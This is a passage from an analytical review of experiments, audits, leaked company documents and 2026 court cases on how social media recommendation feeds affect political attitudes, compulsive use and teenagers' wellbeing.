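An experiment on a real feed can measure how people change, without the assumed rules that a simulation needs. Researchers divide users into groups at random, change the feed for one group and compare the groups afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change to the feed.

Most of the large experiments took place in the United States and measured political attitudes. They most often measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). These feelings are closer to opinions than to lasting wants, so the experiments test only part of Russell's claim.

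### The 2020 election studies

During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics work with its own researchers to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which a random group of consenting users got a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

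Guess and colleagues found that users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. These users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept Facebook's algorithm but moved down all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. They did this for about half of 23,377 users over three months. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The two groups spent about the same time on Facebook, and the treated users became slightly more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

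Their attitudes did not detectably change on any of eight measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The researchers also tested for effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, and none of the 272 estimates was significant. Another experiment by the same collaboration removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds (Princeton SPIA, 2023) and didn't change their attitudes either.

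These results count against the popular idea that feeds polarize people mainly by surrounding them with others who agree. They are weaker evidence about hostile content, because the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or by about one post a day. Political posts also made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw on Facebook, so a large change to the feed can have little effect on the political content someone sees.

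### Meta's emergency changes

The two experiments ran across election day, and Meta altered its algorithm while they were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, even though the changes affected the comparison feed.

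Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share was about 59. If the emergency changes caused a 24% cut, that share would have been roughly 78 without them (59 / 0.76). The algorithmic feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but by 22% instead of 41%. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and their periods only partly overlap, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

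The objection is less damaging to the findings on attitudes, but it affects how far they apply. People with a chronological feed were no less polarized than people with a feed that Meta had temporarily made safer. They might have been less polarized than people with the ordinary feed.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This caveat is fair, but readers could not learn from it that Meta changed the ranking during the experiment. In a later exchange with Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, who co-wrote the study, critics also argued in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that Meta's control over data collection raises questions about reliability and transparency.

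According to Nyhan and colleagues, the lead academics in the collaboration had the final say over the analysis, took no money from Meta and registered their plans in advance, and Meta could not block publication. These safeguards prevented the company from suppressing an unwelcome result, but not from changing the feed during the study.

### Moving hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered volunteers' "For You" feeds on X without needing the platform's permission. The volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and changed the order of posts. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, and posts showing at least four counted as hostile. *Science* published the study in 2025.

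The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feed unchanged for the first three. The extension moved hostile posts down for a random group of the 727 people in one part of the study. It added hostile posts at random positions in the feed for some of the 529 people in the other part.

- **With fewer hostile posts**, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, was 0.15 to 4.06.
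- **With more hostile posts**, people felt 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79.

Each true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. But feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as the researchers had predicted. About three-quarters of participants also did not notice that the extension had affected their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

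In surveys inside the feed, anger and sadness also changed by about four to five points out of 100. These changes had disappeared by the follow-up survey, so the emotional effect was probably brief.

The amount of hostile content affected may explain why this study found an effect and the 2020 studies did not. The extension moved down a median of 22 hostile posts per user per day, whereas the change by Nyhan and colleagues removed about one uncivil post. The users also differed, because Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

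The result shows that hostile posts affect people's feelings, but not that engagement ranking makes those posts more common in feeds. Hostile political posts did not attract more engagement than other political posts, but political posts as a whole attracted more than non-political ones. A ranker that maximizes engagement may therefore increase hostility simply by showing more politics.

### Slanted video recommendations

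*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 people in total. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube but made more one-sided recommendations.

In three of the experiments, participants could choose up to five videos and saw four suggestions after each. For one group, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the last video, while for the other group the suggestions were split evenly between the two sides. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

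The slanted suggestions changed which videos people picked and how long they watched, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The first video, which the researchers assigned, did affect moderates' attitudes, so the videos themselves could change people's views.

Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. The experiment is good evidence that a single evening of one-sided recommendations does not radicalize large numbers of people, but a gradual process of the kind Russell describes would hardly have started within a session. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

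### Switching the algorithm on and off

In the 2020 studies, researchers took the algorithmic feed away from people who already used one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both removing the algorithm and turning it on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could observe what happened when some of these people switched to the algorithmic one.

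| Outcome (standard deviations) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

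Of those who switched the algorithm on, 25% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the political questions, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching off did not reverse the effect. The index rose by 0.02, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 (calculated from the published P value), whereas a full reversal would have lowered it by 0.12. Three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of a reversal.

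The most likely explanation is that people act on what the algorithm shows them. On X, it showed more conservative posts and far fewer from news organisations, whose share fell from 27% to 11%. People who had just switched it on began to follow conservative activists. The researchers reconstructed these people's chronological feeds and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of those who had never switched.

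This influence outlasts the algorithm because users still follow the accounts it recommended. In a hypothetical example, a woman follows 40 accounts, four of which belong to activists. The algorithm recommends ten more activists, and she follows them all. If every account posts equally often, the activists' share of her chronological feed rises from 10% to 28%, or 14 of every 50 posts. If a researcher then turns the algorithm off, the recommendations stop, but the woman still follows the 14 activists.

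Opinions can also persist simply because people remember arguments after a feed stops repeating them. In either case, when an experiment switches an algorithm off for one group, both groups have already used it, possibly for years. The experiment therefore measures only the part of the algorithm's influence that fades once it is gone. The 2020 results are compatible with a large past effect, but they don't show one.

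The asymmetry could also reflect who chooses a chronological feed. In this study, these users were older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and the asymmetry remained, but these users may also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as a desire for control. The effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and the study covered only one platform during one summer.

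Feelings towards the parties didn't change in either direction. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions about current issues may shift within weeks, while political identities take much longer to change.

If the explanation about followed accounts is right, it also limits what users gain from the option without profiling that the Digital Services Act requires. When people switch to that option after years on an engagement-based feed, much of the old feed's influence may remain.

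Other experiments on the same platform measured different outcomes. Twitter had kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used them as a comparison group to show that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. That experiment measured exposure but not attitudes. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), researchers gave X users a week of each feed and found that the news they saw changed a lot, but their attitudes towards their news and the platform stayed mostly the same.

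### Ranking by goals other than engagement

A misspecified objective would matter less if nobody could find a better one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives, three of them from a competition among researchers. A browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 American adults over six months around the 2024 election. The control group kept the platforms' own ranking.

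| Feed | What it did | Effect on polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Lower, not significant |
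| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

Together, the five feeds lowered polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree fall in the feeling thermometer gap. That gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the fall would undo roughly two and a half years of change. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

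This evidence is encouraging but not strong. The polarization result was significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the feeds had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the ten would still look significant about 40% of the time. The result is more credible because all five estimates were in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a change of similar size. Survey participation also fell from 16,823 people in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, though the researchers found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed.

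With the reordered feeds, active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The rise suggests that X's own ranking did not maximize time on the site. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a feed that avoided shifting users' preferences lost about 30% of its engagement. The losses on Facebook and Reddit were far smaller, although the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

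Users of the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Yet Add News was among the best feeds for reducing polarization. An objective chosen for the good of society can also differ from what users want, and anyone who replaces engagement with such an objective has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

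*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a study led by William Brady, compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one and one redesigned to give less weight to extreme political users. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 US partisans each used one of the three feeds on the social network Bluesky. Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, reports that the engagement-based feed amplified toxic and emotional political posts, and that the redesign reduced this without spoiling users' experience of the platform.

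Participants' own partisan hostility and views on issues did not change significantly, but the study was too small to settle that question. A referee for Brady's study had warned that the planned sample of 1,600 could detect effects of 0.10 standard deviations, whereas one of the larger effects in earlier research was 0.03 to 0.06. Detecting an effect of 0.03 takes about 17,400 people in each group under the usual assumptions, though fewer are needed if researchers survey the same people repeatedly.

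### Self-control and habit

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song directly studied whether people use feeds more than they want to, which is hard to judge from their political attitudes. Their experiment included about 2,000 American smartphone users.

In one experiment, researchers paid one group to cut its use of social media for three weeks. The group kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. Another group received a tool for limiting its own future screen time. This group chose to restrict itself, which people happy with their use would have no reason to do, and its use of the apps fell by about 16%. From these results and an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

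This supports the idea behind Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which an impulsive self keeps scrolling after the considered self has lost interest. A company that measured only time spent would count that 31% as success. But the experiment varied payments and limits, not ranking. Notifications, boredom and friends' messages also keep people on their phones, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the problem a recommender causes.

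The 2020 studies supply part of the missing evidence by showing that people with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Nobody measured whether they were glad to spend less time there. An experiment that changed the ranking and also let people set limits could show whether engagement-based ranking mostly adds time that users value or time they would rather not spend.

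Quitting a platform has different effects from changing its feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments in which people deactivated Facebook. Deactivation reduced political polarization in the 2018 experiment. In the 2020 experiment, it may have lowered support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

### What these designs cannot show

The longest of the feed experiments that measured attitudes lasted six months. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot measure the effects of earlier use or effects that build up over years. They found no evidence that results differed by how long people had been on Facebook, but nearly everyone in such a study has already used the platform for some time.

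An experiment on individuals changes a few thousand feeds and leaves the rest of the platform alone. If engagement-based ranking leads politicians to post angrier messages, people in both groups read those messages, so comparing the groups won't show this effect. Stray and colleagues expect their feeds to work better if a platform adopted them for everyone, because less polarized users would share less divisive content and creators would adapt. This is plausible, but they could not test it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate that chronological feeds would make the whole debate on X less segregated even though individuals' attitudes would stay the same, but this result depends on the model's assumptions.

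The participants in these experiments were adults, so the strongest type of evidence doesn't cover children, the group regulators worry about most. Experiments on children require parents' consent, and it would be hard to justify showing children a feed that researchers suspect is harmful.

None of these studies measured what people wanted before and after and then checked whether a change lasted, so none could demonstrate preference shaping. The study by Gauthier and colleagues came closest because it measured policy priorities, which record which problems people care about and not only what they believe. But participants answered at the end of the seven weeks, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Users did continue to follow new accounts, which is evidence of lasting behaviour, but people often leave such lists alone out of inertia.

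### Do the null results support a minimal-risk label?

A null result means researchers did not detect an effect. How much it rules out depends on the confidence interval and what they measured.

Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on their eight measures. An effect just below that size would be small for one person, but 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month at the time. Suppose hostility towards the other party follows a bell curve and 10% of users are hostile enough to count as extreme. The table shows what would happen if the feed made everyone slightly more hostile.

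| Shift (standard deviations) | Share above the line | Additional people among 231 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 0.03 | 10.5% | 1.2 million |
| 0.12 | 12.3% | 5.2 million |

The last row is an upper limit, not an estimate. Most of the study's results were close to zero, and for affective polarization the sample was large enough to detect a shift as small as 0.019. The feed could also have made people slightly less hostile. Still, a null result that looks reassuring for an individual doesn't rule out a change in a million people.

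Averages can also hide a severe effect on a few users. If a feed moved one user in 1,000 by a full standard deviation and left everyone else alone, the average would change by 0.001 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 16 million people in each group to detect that change. On a platform with 45 million users, the feed would affect 45,000 people.

The null results weaken one argument for stricter regulation. When the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to list the largest feeds as high-risk, it relied heavily on the feeds' influence on public opinion and elections. Six weeks later, the best experiments then available found no such influence on attitudes. Negotiators who removed the entry in December could reasonably have doubted that part of Parliament's case, since the results by Piccardi and Gauthier had not yet appeared.

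The Commission's press release covered risks to people's rights and safety in general, but the 2020 studies did not measure compulsive use, sleep or eating disorders, and could not have measured harm to children. Their null results on political attitudes are therefore not evidence that feeds don't cause these other harms.

To show that a treatment is safe, medical researchers decide in advance how much harm would be too much, and then run a study large enough to rule it out. The 2020 collaboration had one precaution of this kind, a rule to stop early if the experimental feed affected participants' welfare far more than expected. No regulator had set such a limit for the ordinary feed, so no experiment could show that its risk was minimal.

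## What audits, surveys and company documents show

The feed experiments followed adults for six months at most and mainly measured political attitudes. Researchers, campaigners and courts have also studied live feeds by recording what they recommend, surveying users, and reading what companies wrote about their own products. This evidence covers some of what the experiments missed, including teenagers and compulsive use, but shows less clearly what the feed itself caused.

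### Twitter's ranking and its users' answers

An audit records what a recommender shows under known conditions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten posts that the engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order.

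| Measure | Engagement-based compared with chronological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

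The last two rows are the most relevant to whether the objective was misspecified. People slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological selection. In Twitter's own tests, the same ranking had made people spend more time on the platform, so engagement was a poor guide to which political posts users said they wanted.

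These figures are larger than most of those from the experiments, but the two are not comparable. The standard deviation here measures how much answers vary from post to post. Participants also answered right after reading each post, and a person who feels worse about the other party after an angry post may no longer feel that way the next day.

Milli and colleagues also used people's answers to simulate a feed, keeping the ten posts out of about 20 that each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed that follows users' stated wishes could therefore become more one-sided, although a platform would choose from far more than 20 posts.

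The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit captured their feeds only at particular moments. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, since the chronological feeds probably included accounts the algorithm had recommended.

### Separating YouTube's recommendations from its users' choices

An automated account, or bot, that clicks on recommendations may end up watching partisan videos, but this does not prove that the recommender causes people to watch them. People might have found the same videos, or worse ones, on their own. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) built a comparison to deal with this problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

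Researchers took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed only recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one chose at random from the sidebar, and one chose at random from the homepage.

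On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that popular accounts of widespread algorithmic manipulation are overstated.

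This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube pushes typical viewers towards political extremes, but much weaker evidence about whether its recommendations shape viewers' preferences. The bots have no preferences that recommendations could change, and the method counts any difference between a person and the bots that follow recommendations as the person's own preference. If YouTube's recommendations had given a man his taste for far-right videos two years earlier, the study would count that taste as his own.

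The averages can also hide how a recommender serves people who look for extreme videos. Suppose three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot that chooses at random will pick one of them 10% of the time, while a viewer who wants such videos can pick one every time. The bot's results make the recommender look moderate, although it suggested every far-right video the viewer watched.

The results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm. YouTube said the change cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. If so, earlier critics may have been right about the system they saw. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and the histories did not include viewing on phones.

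### Test accounts on TikTok

In 2023 the human rights organisation Amnesty International tested what TikTok shows to teenagers who seem sad, using accounts that posed as children in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. Amnesty reports that in its manual tests, more than half of the videos in the feed concerned mental health struggles after 3 to 20 minutes. Some videos romanticised or encouraged suicide.

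The organisation repeated the exercise in France for Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), which combined manual and automated tests. The manual part used three accounts, according to JURIST's *TikTok ‘rabbit holes’ still drive youth towards suicidal content* (2025). Within three to four hours, the feed was showing videos that romanticised suicide to teenage test accounts. Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern University, who analysed the results, said the accounts had not liked or shared the sad videos, but had only watched them and skipped others.

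A user only has to linger on a video to influence a ranker that predicts watch time. The ranker can't distinguish a teenager who lingers because the video helps from one who lingers because it hurts.

The tests show that TikTok's feed can lead an account to harmful videos, but not how often this happens to real teenagers. Three accounts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, even for accounts that behave the same way. If the feed led only 37% of such accounts to harmful videos, all three test accounts would still reach them about one time in 20. The larger unknown is how many teenagers behave like the test accounts. The table assumes a platform with two million teenage users.

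| Share of teenagers who watch like the test accounts | Number reached if the feed responds to 37% of them | Number reached if it responds to all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74 | 200 |
| 1% | 7,400 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 74,000 | 200,000 |

TikTok has objected that tests of this kind do not reflect how real people use the app. The objection is fair when the tests are used to estimate how often teenagers are shown sad videos, because a tester who watches every sad video for hours is more consistent than most teenagers, who also watch football and cooking. But a depressed teenager might behave much like the tester, and depressed teenagers are at the greatest risk.

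How useful test accounts are depends on the legal question. Regulators use crash tests because they show what will happen in a foreseeable situation, even though they don't show how often people crash. Test accounts can serve the same purpose for a rule that forbids a platform to promote suicide videos to minors. They are less useful for deciding whether a system is "minimal risk", since risk under the AI Act combines severity with probability.

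### What users say about their feeds

Surveys can reach thousands of people, but they seldom include questions about ranking. In autumn 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,391 American teenagers, and 45% said they spent too much time on social media. This suggests that many teenagers would like to spend less time on it, but it does not isolate the effect of the feed.

In the same survey, 48% of teenagers said that social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14% said so about themselves. Teenagers may notice harm more easily in others, or they may be repeating what they have heard from adults. Campaigners and companies can give different impressions of the harm by choosing which answer to quote.

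The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied recommendations more directly. In 2020 and 2021 its volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Of 3,362 reports, 71% concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. But a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of watch time, so about 70% of regrets would come from recommendations even if recommended videos were no worse than others.

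A more useful result is that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. But people choose what they search for, so any system that suggests unfamiliar things would probably produce some difference. The volunteers had also installed a tool for reporting regrets, which satisfied users have little reason to do.

Asking people whether they would prefer a different feed also gives no simple answer. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, users on average slightly preferred the posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking. Most participants in the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues already used the algorithmic feed, which may mean that they liked it or only that they had never changed the setting.

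None of these surveys could detect preference shaping, because none asked the same people what they wanted before and after using a feed.

### Facebook's 64% and the change of 2018

Companies can run experiments on millions of users and link what people saw to what they did next. Their internal documents are therefore valuable, but the figures often reach the public without the information needed to interpret them.

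The best-known figure comes from a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, which the Wall Street Journal revealed in May 2020. According to the presentation, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools, mostly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". The presentation covered large political groups in Germany, more than a third of which contained extremist content.

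The 64% figure is the share of joins to extremist groups that came through Facebook's recommendations. It is not a share of Facebook's users, of the groups it recommended, or even of the people who joined, since someone who joined 20 groups counts 20 times. To judge how common the problem was, a reader would also need the total number of these joins and the share of joins to all groups that came through recommendations. If that share was also 64%, the tools promoted extremist groups no more than any others.

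It is also hard to tell how much activity is "due to" recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of shoppers who look at winter gloves on Amazon and click on a recommended hat. Some of them would have searched for a hat anyway, so counting clicks overstates the recommender's effect. The researchers estimated that at least three-quarters of the recommendation clicks they studied on Amazon would have happened without the recommendations.

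If the same were true of Facebook's groups, recommendations would have caused at most 16% of the joins (a quarter of 64%). The share could easily be higher, because people who need a hat would look for one without a recommendation, whereas many people would never have looked for an obscure private group. Facebook replied that it had learned a lot since 2016 and was no longer the same company.

Facebook chose a new objective for its feed in 2018 with good intentions. That January, it announced that the feed would favour "meaningful" interactions between friends and family over passive viewing. According to documents that the Wall Street Journal published in September 2021, a like then earned a post one point, a reaction or a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30.

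Facebook treated comments and reshares as signs that people cared about a post, but people also comment when they are angry. Its own researchers later warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Political parties in Europe told the company that the ranking change had pushed them towards attacks. One party estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%.

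That last figure is one party's estimate of its own behaviour, and parties have reason to blame Facebook for their negative campaigning. Still, it describes an effect on what politicians write, which the experiments could not measure. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that partisanship in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed.

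### Internal research on teenagers

The same leaks included a slide on Instagram stating that the company made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The underlying figure, 32%, referred only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. If, hypothetically, 40% of girls felt that way, the share of all girls would be about 13%. Facebook replied that most girls with this problem had said Instagram made it better or had no effect. Both descriptions fit the data, but the data can't show what Instagram caused because the girls were giving their own view of the cause.

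TikTok's internal research became public in October 2024, after a group of US states sued the company. Kentucky had failed to black out parts of its complaint properly, and public radio journalists read the hidden passages. Three of the findings illustrate how much context matters:

- **260 videos.** TikTok had worked out that people form a habit after watching this many, which can take under 35 minutes if each lasts eight seconds. The state added that such a user is likely to become addicted, but a habit is not the same as an addiction. People who enjoy the app also watch more videos, so the figure may partly identify who was going to stay anyway.
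- **A minute and a half.** A tool that reminded teenagers to take a break reduced their use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%. This is a useful measurement because it compares use with and without the tool. It is evidence that the safeguard was weak, but it does not measure the effect of the feed.
- **Compulsive use.** An internal document linked compulsive use to anxiety, weaker memory and lost sleep. A link of this kind can run in either direction, since anxious people may use the app more.

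TikTok accused the states of cherry-picking misleading quotes and taking outdated documents out of context. It also pointed to safeguards such as default time limits for minors. Lawyers suing a company do select the most damaging passages, and employees write slides to win arguments as well as to report facts. TikTok could let readers check the quotes in context by publishing the full studies.

Even a selective set of documents can prove that a company knew about a concern. Once an employee had written that a tool barely reduced screen time, managers could no longer assume that it worked. The company's knowledge is not evidence of how common the harm is, but it is central in court.

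### The 2026 trials

The first of these cases to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta (which owns Instagram and Facebook) and YouTube as the defendants.

KGM's lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The lawsuit also named likes and algorithmic recommendation engines, according to the Cobb County Courier. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of what KGM had watched, because Section 230, a US law, shields companies from liability for users' posts. Jurors could therefore consider the endless feed, but not whether the videos in it were harmful.

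Before the trial, the companies asked the court to exclude the opinions of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, according to the ruling in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025). General causation means that social media can cause this type of harm, while specific causation means that it harmed a particular person. The companies also challenged individual witnesses, including the psychiatrist Anna Lembke and the paediatrician Dimitri Christakis.

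Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed jurors to hear expert testimony on how social media affects young people, although the companies had called the experts unreliable (Bloomberg Government, *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, 2025). Such a ruling lets jurors weigh an expert's opinion but does not mean that the court or scientists agree with it.

On whether social media had harmed KGM in particular, Meta said that none of her therapists had identified it as the cause of her problems. The companies blamed her parents' divorce, verbal abuse in the family, and difficulties at school and with other people, according to MLex (2026). YouTube said she had spent an average of about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos.

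KGM had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. She did not have to prove that social media was the only or main cause, so she could win even if a troubled home had also contributed. On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies liable. It awarded $3 million in damages, holding Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies.

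The verdict is the jurors' opinion after about a month of arguments and evidence about one user. It does not divide the harm among the features, so it cannot show whether KGM would have been better off with an endless chronological feed. One case also cannot show how many others are like it, especially when lawyers choose early cases to test the arguments for thousands more.

Both companies disputed the result. Meta called teenage mental health "profoundly complex" and said that no single app could account for it. Google said YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June, Kuhl refused to order a new trial. Her ruling refers to "substantial evidence" that Meta had caused KGM's harms, including addiction, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins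 Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The legal scholar Eric Goldman listed possible grounds for appeal in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. One is that KGM's earlier trauma makes it hard to show what the apps caused. Others concern Section 230, free speech, and whether product liability law, which courts developed for physical products and injuries, applies to an app. An appeals court could overturn the verdict on those legal questions without deciding whether the apps harmed her.

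### Other verdicts and settlements

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay up to $375 million. That case is weaker evidence about feeds because, as TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* explains, it also concerned adults who prey on children. Meta said it works hard to keep people safe and would continue to defend itself. The privacy group EPIC reports that the judgment had grown to nearly $1 billion by August.

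That month, a larger case that 29 states had brought against Meta in 2023 went to trial in Oakland. According to EPIC, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the two sides announced a settlement on 26 August, after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying in defence of the company's record.

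Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its main rivals adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Even the full amount comes to about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The agreement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it.

The terms of Meta's settlement, set out in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), mostly restrict when and how long minors can use the apps. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Minors can also choose a non-personalized feed. For those who don't, none of the announced terms changes what the ranking maximizes during the two hours.

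Meta settled another Los Angeles case in October, during jury selection, and Snap settled in November, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* and *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. A settlement ends a case without a jury deciding what caused the harm. Companies may settle because they expect to lose, or because they want to avoid publicity or the cost of a trial.

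### What was available to the AI Act's drafters

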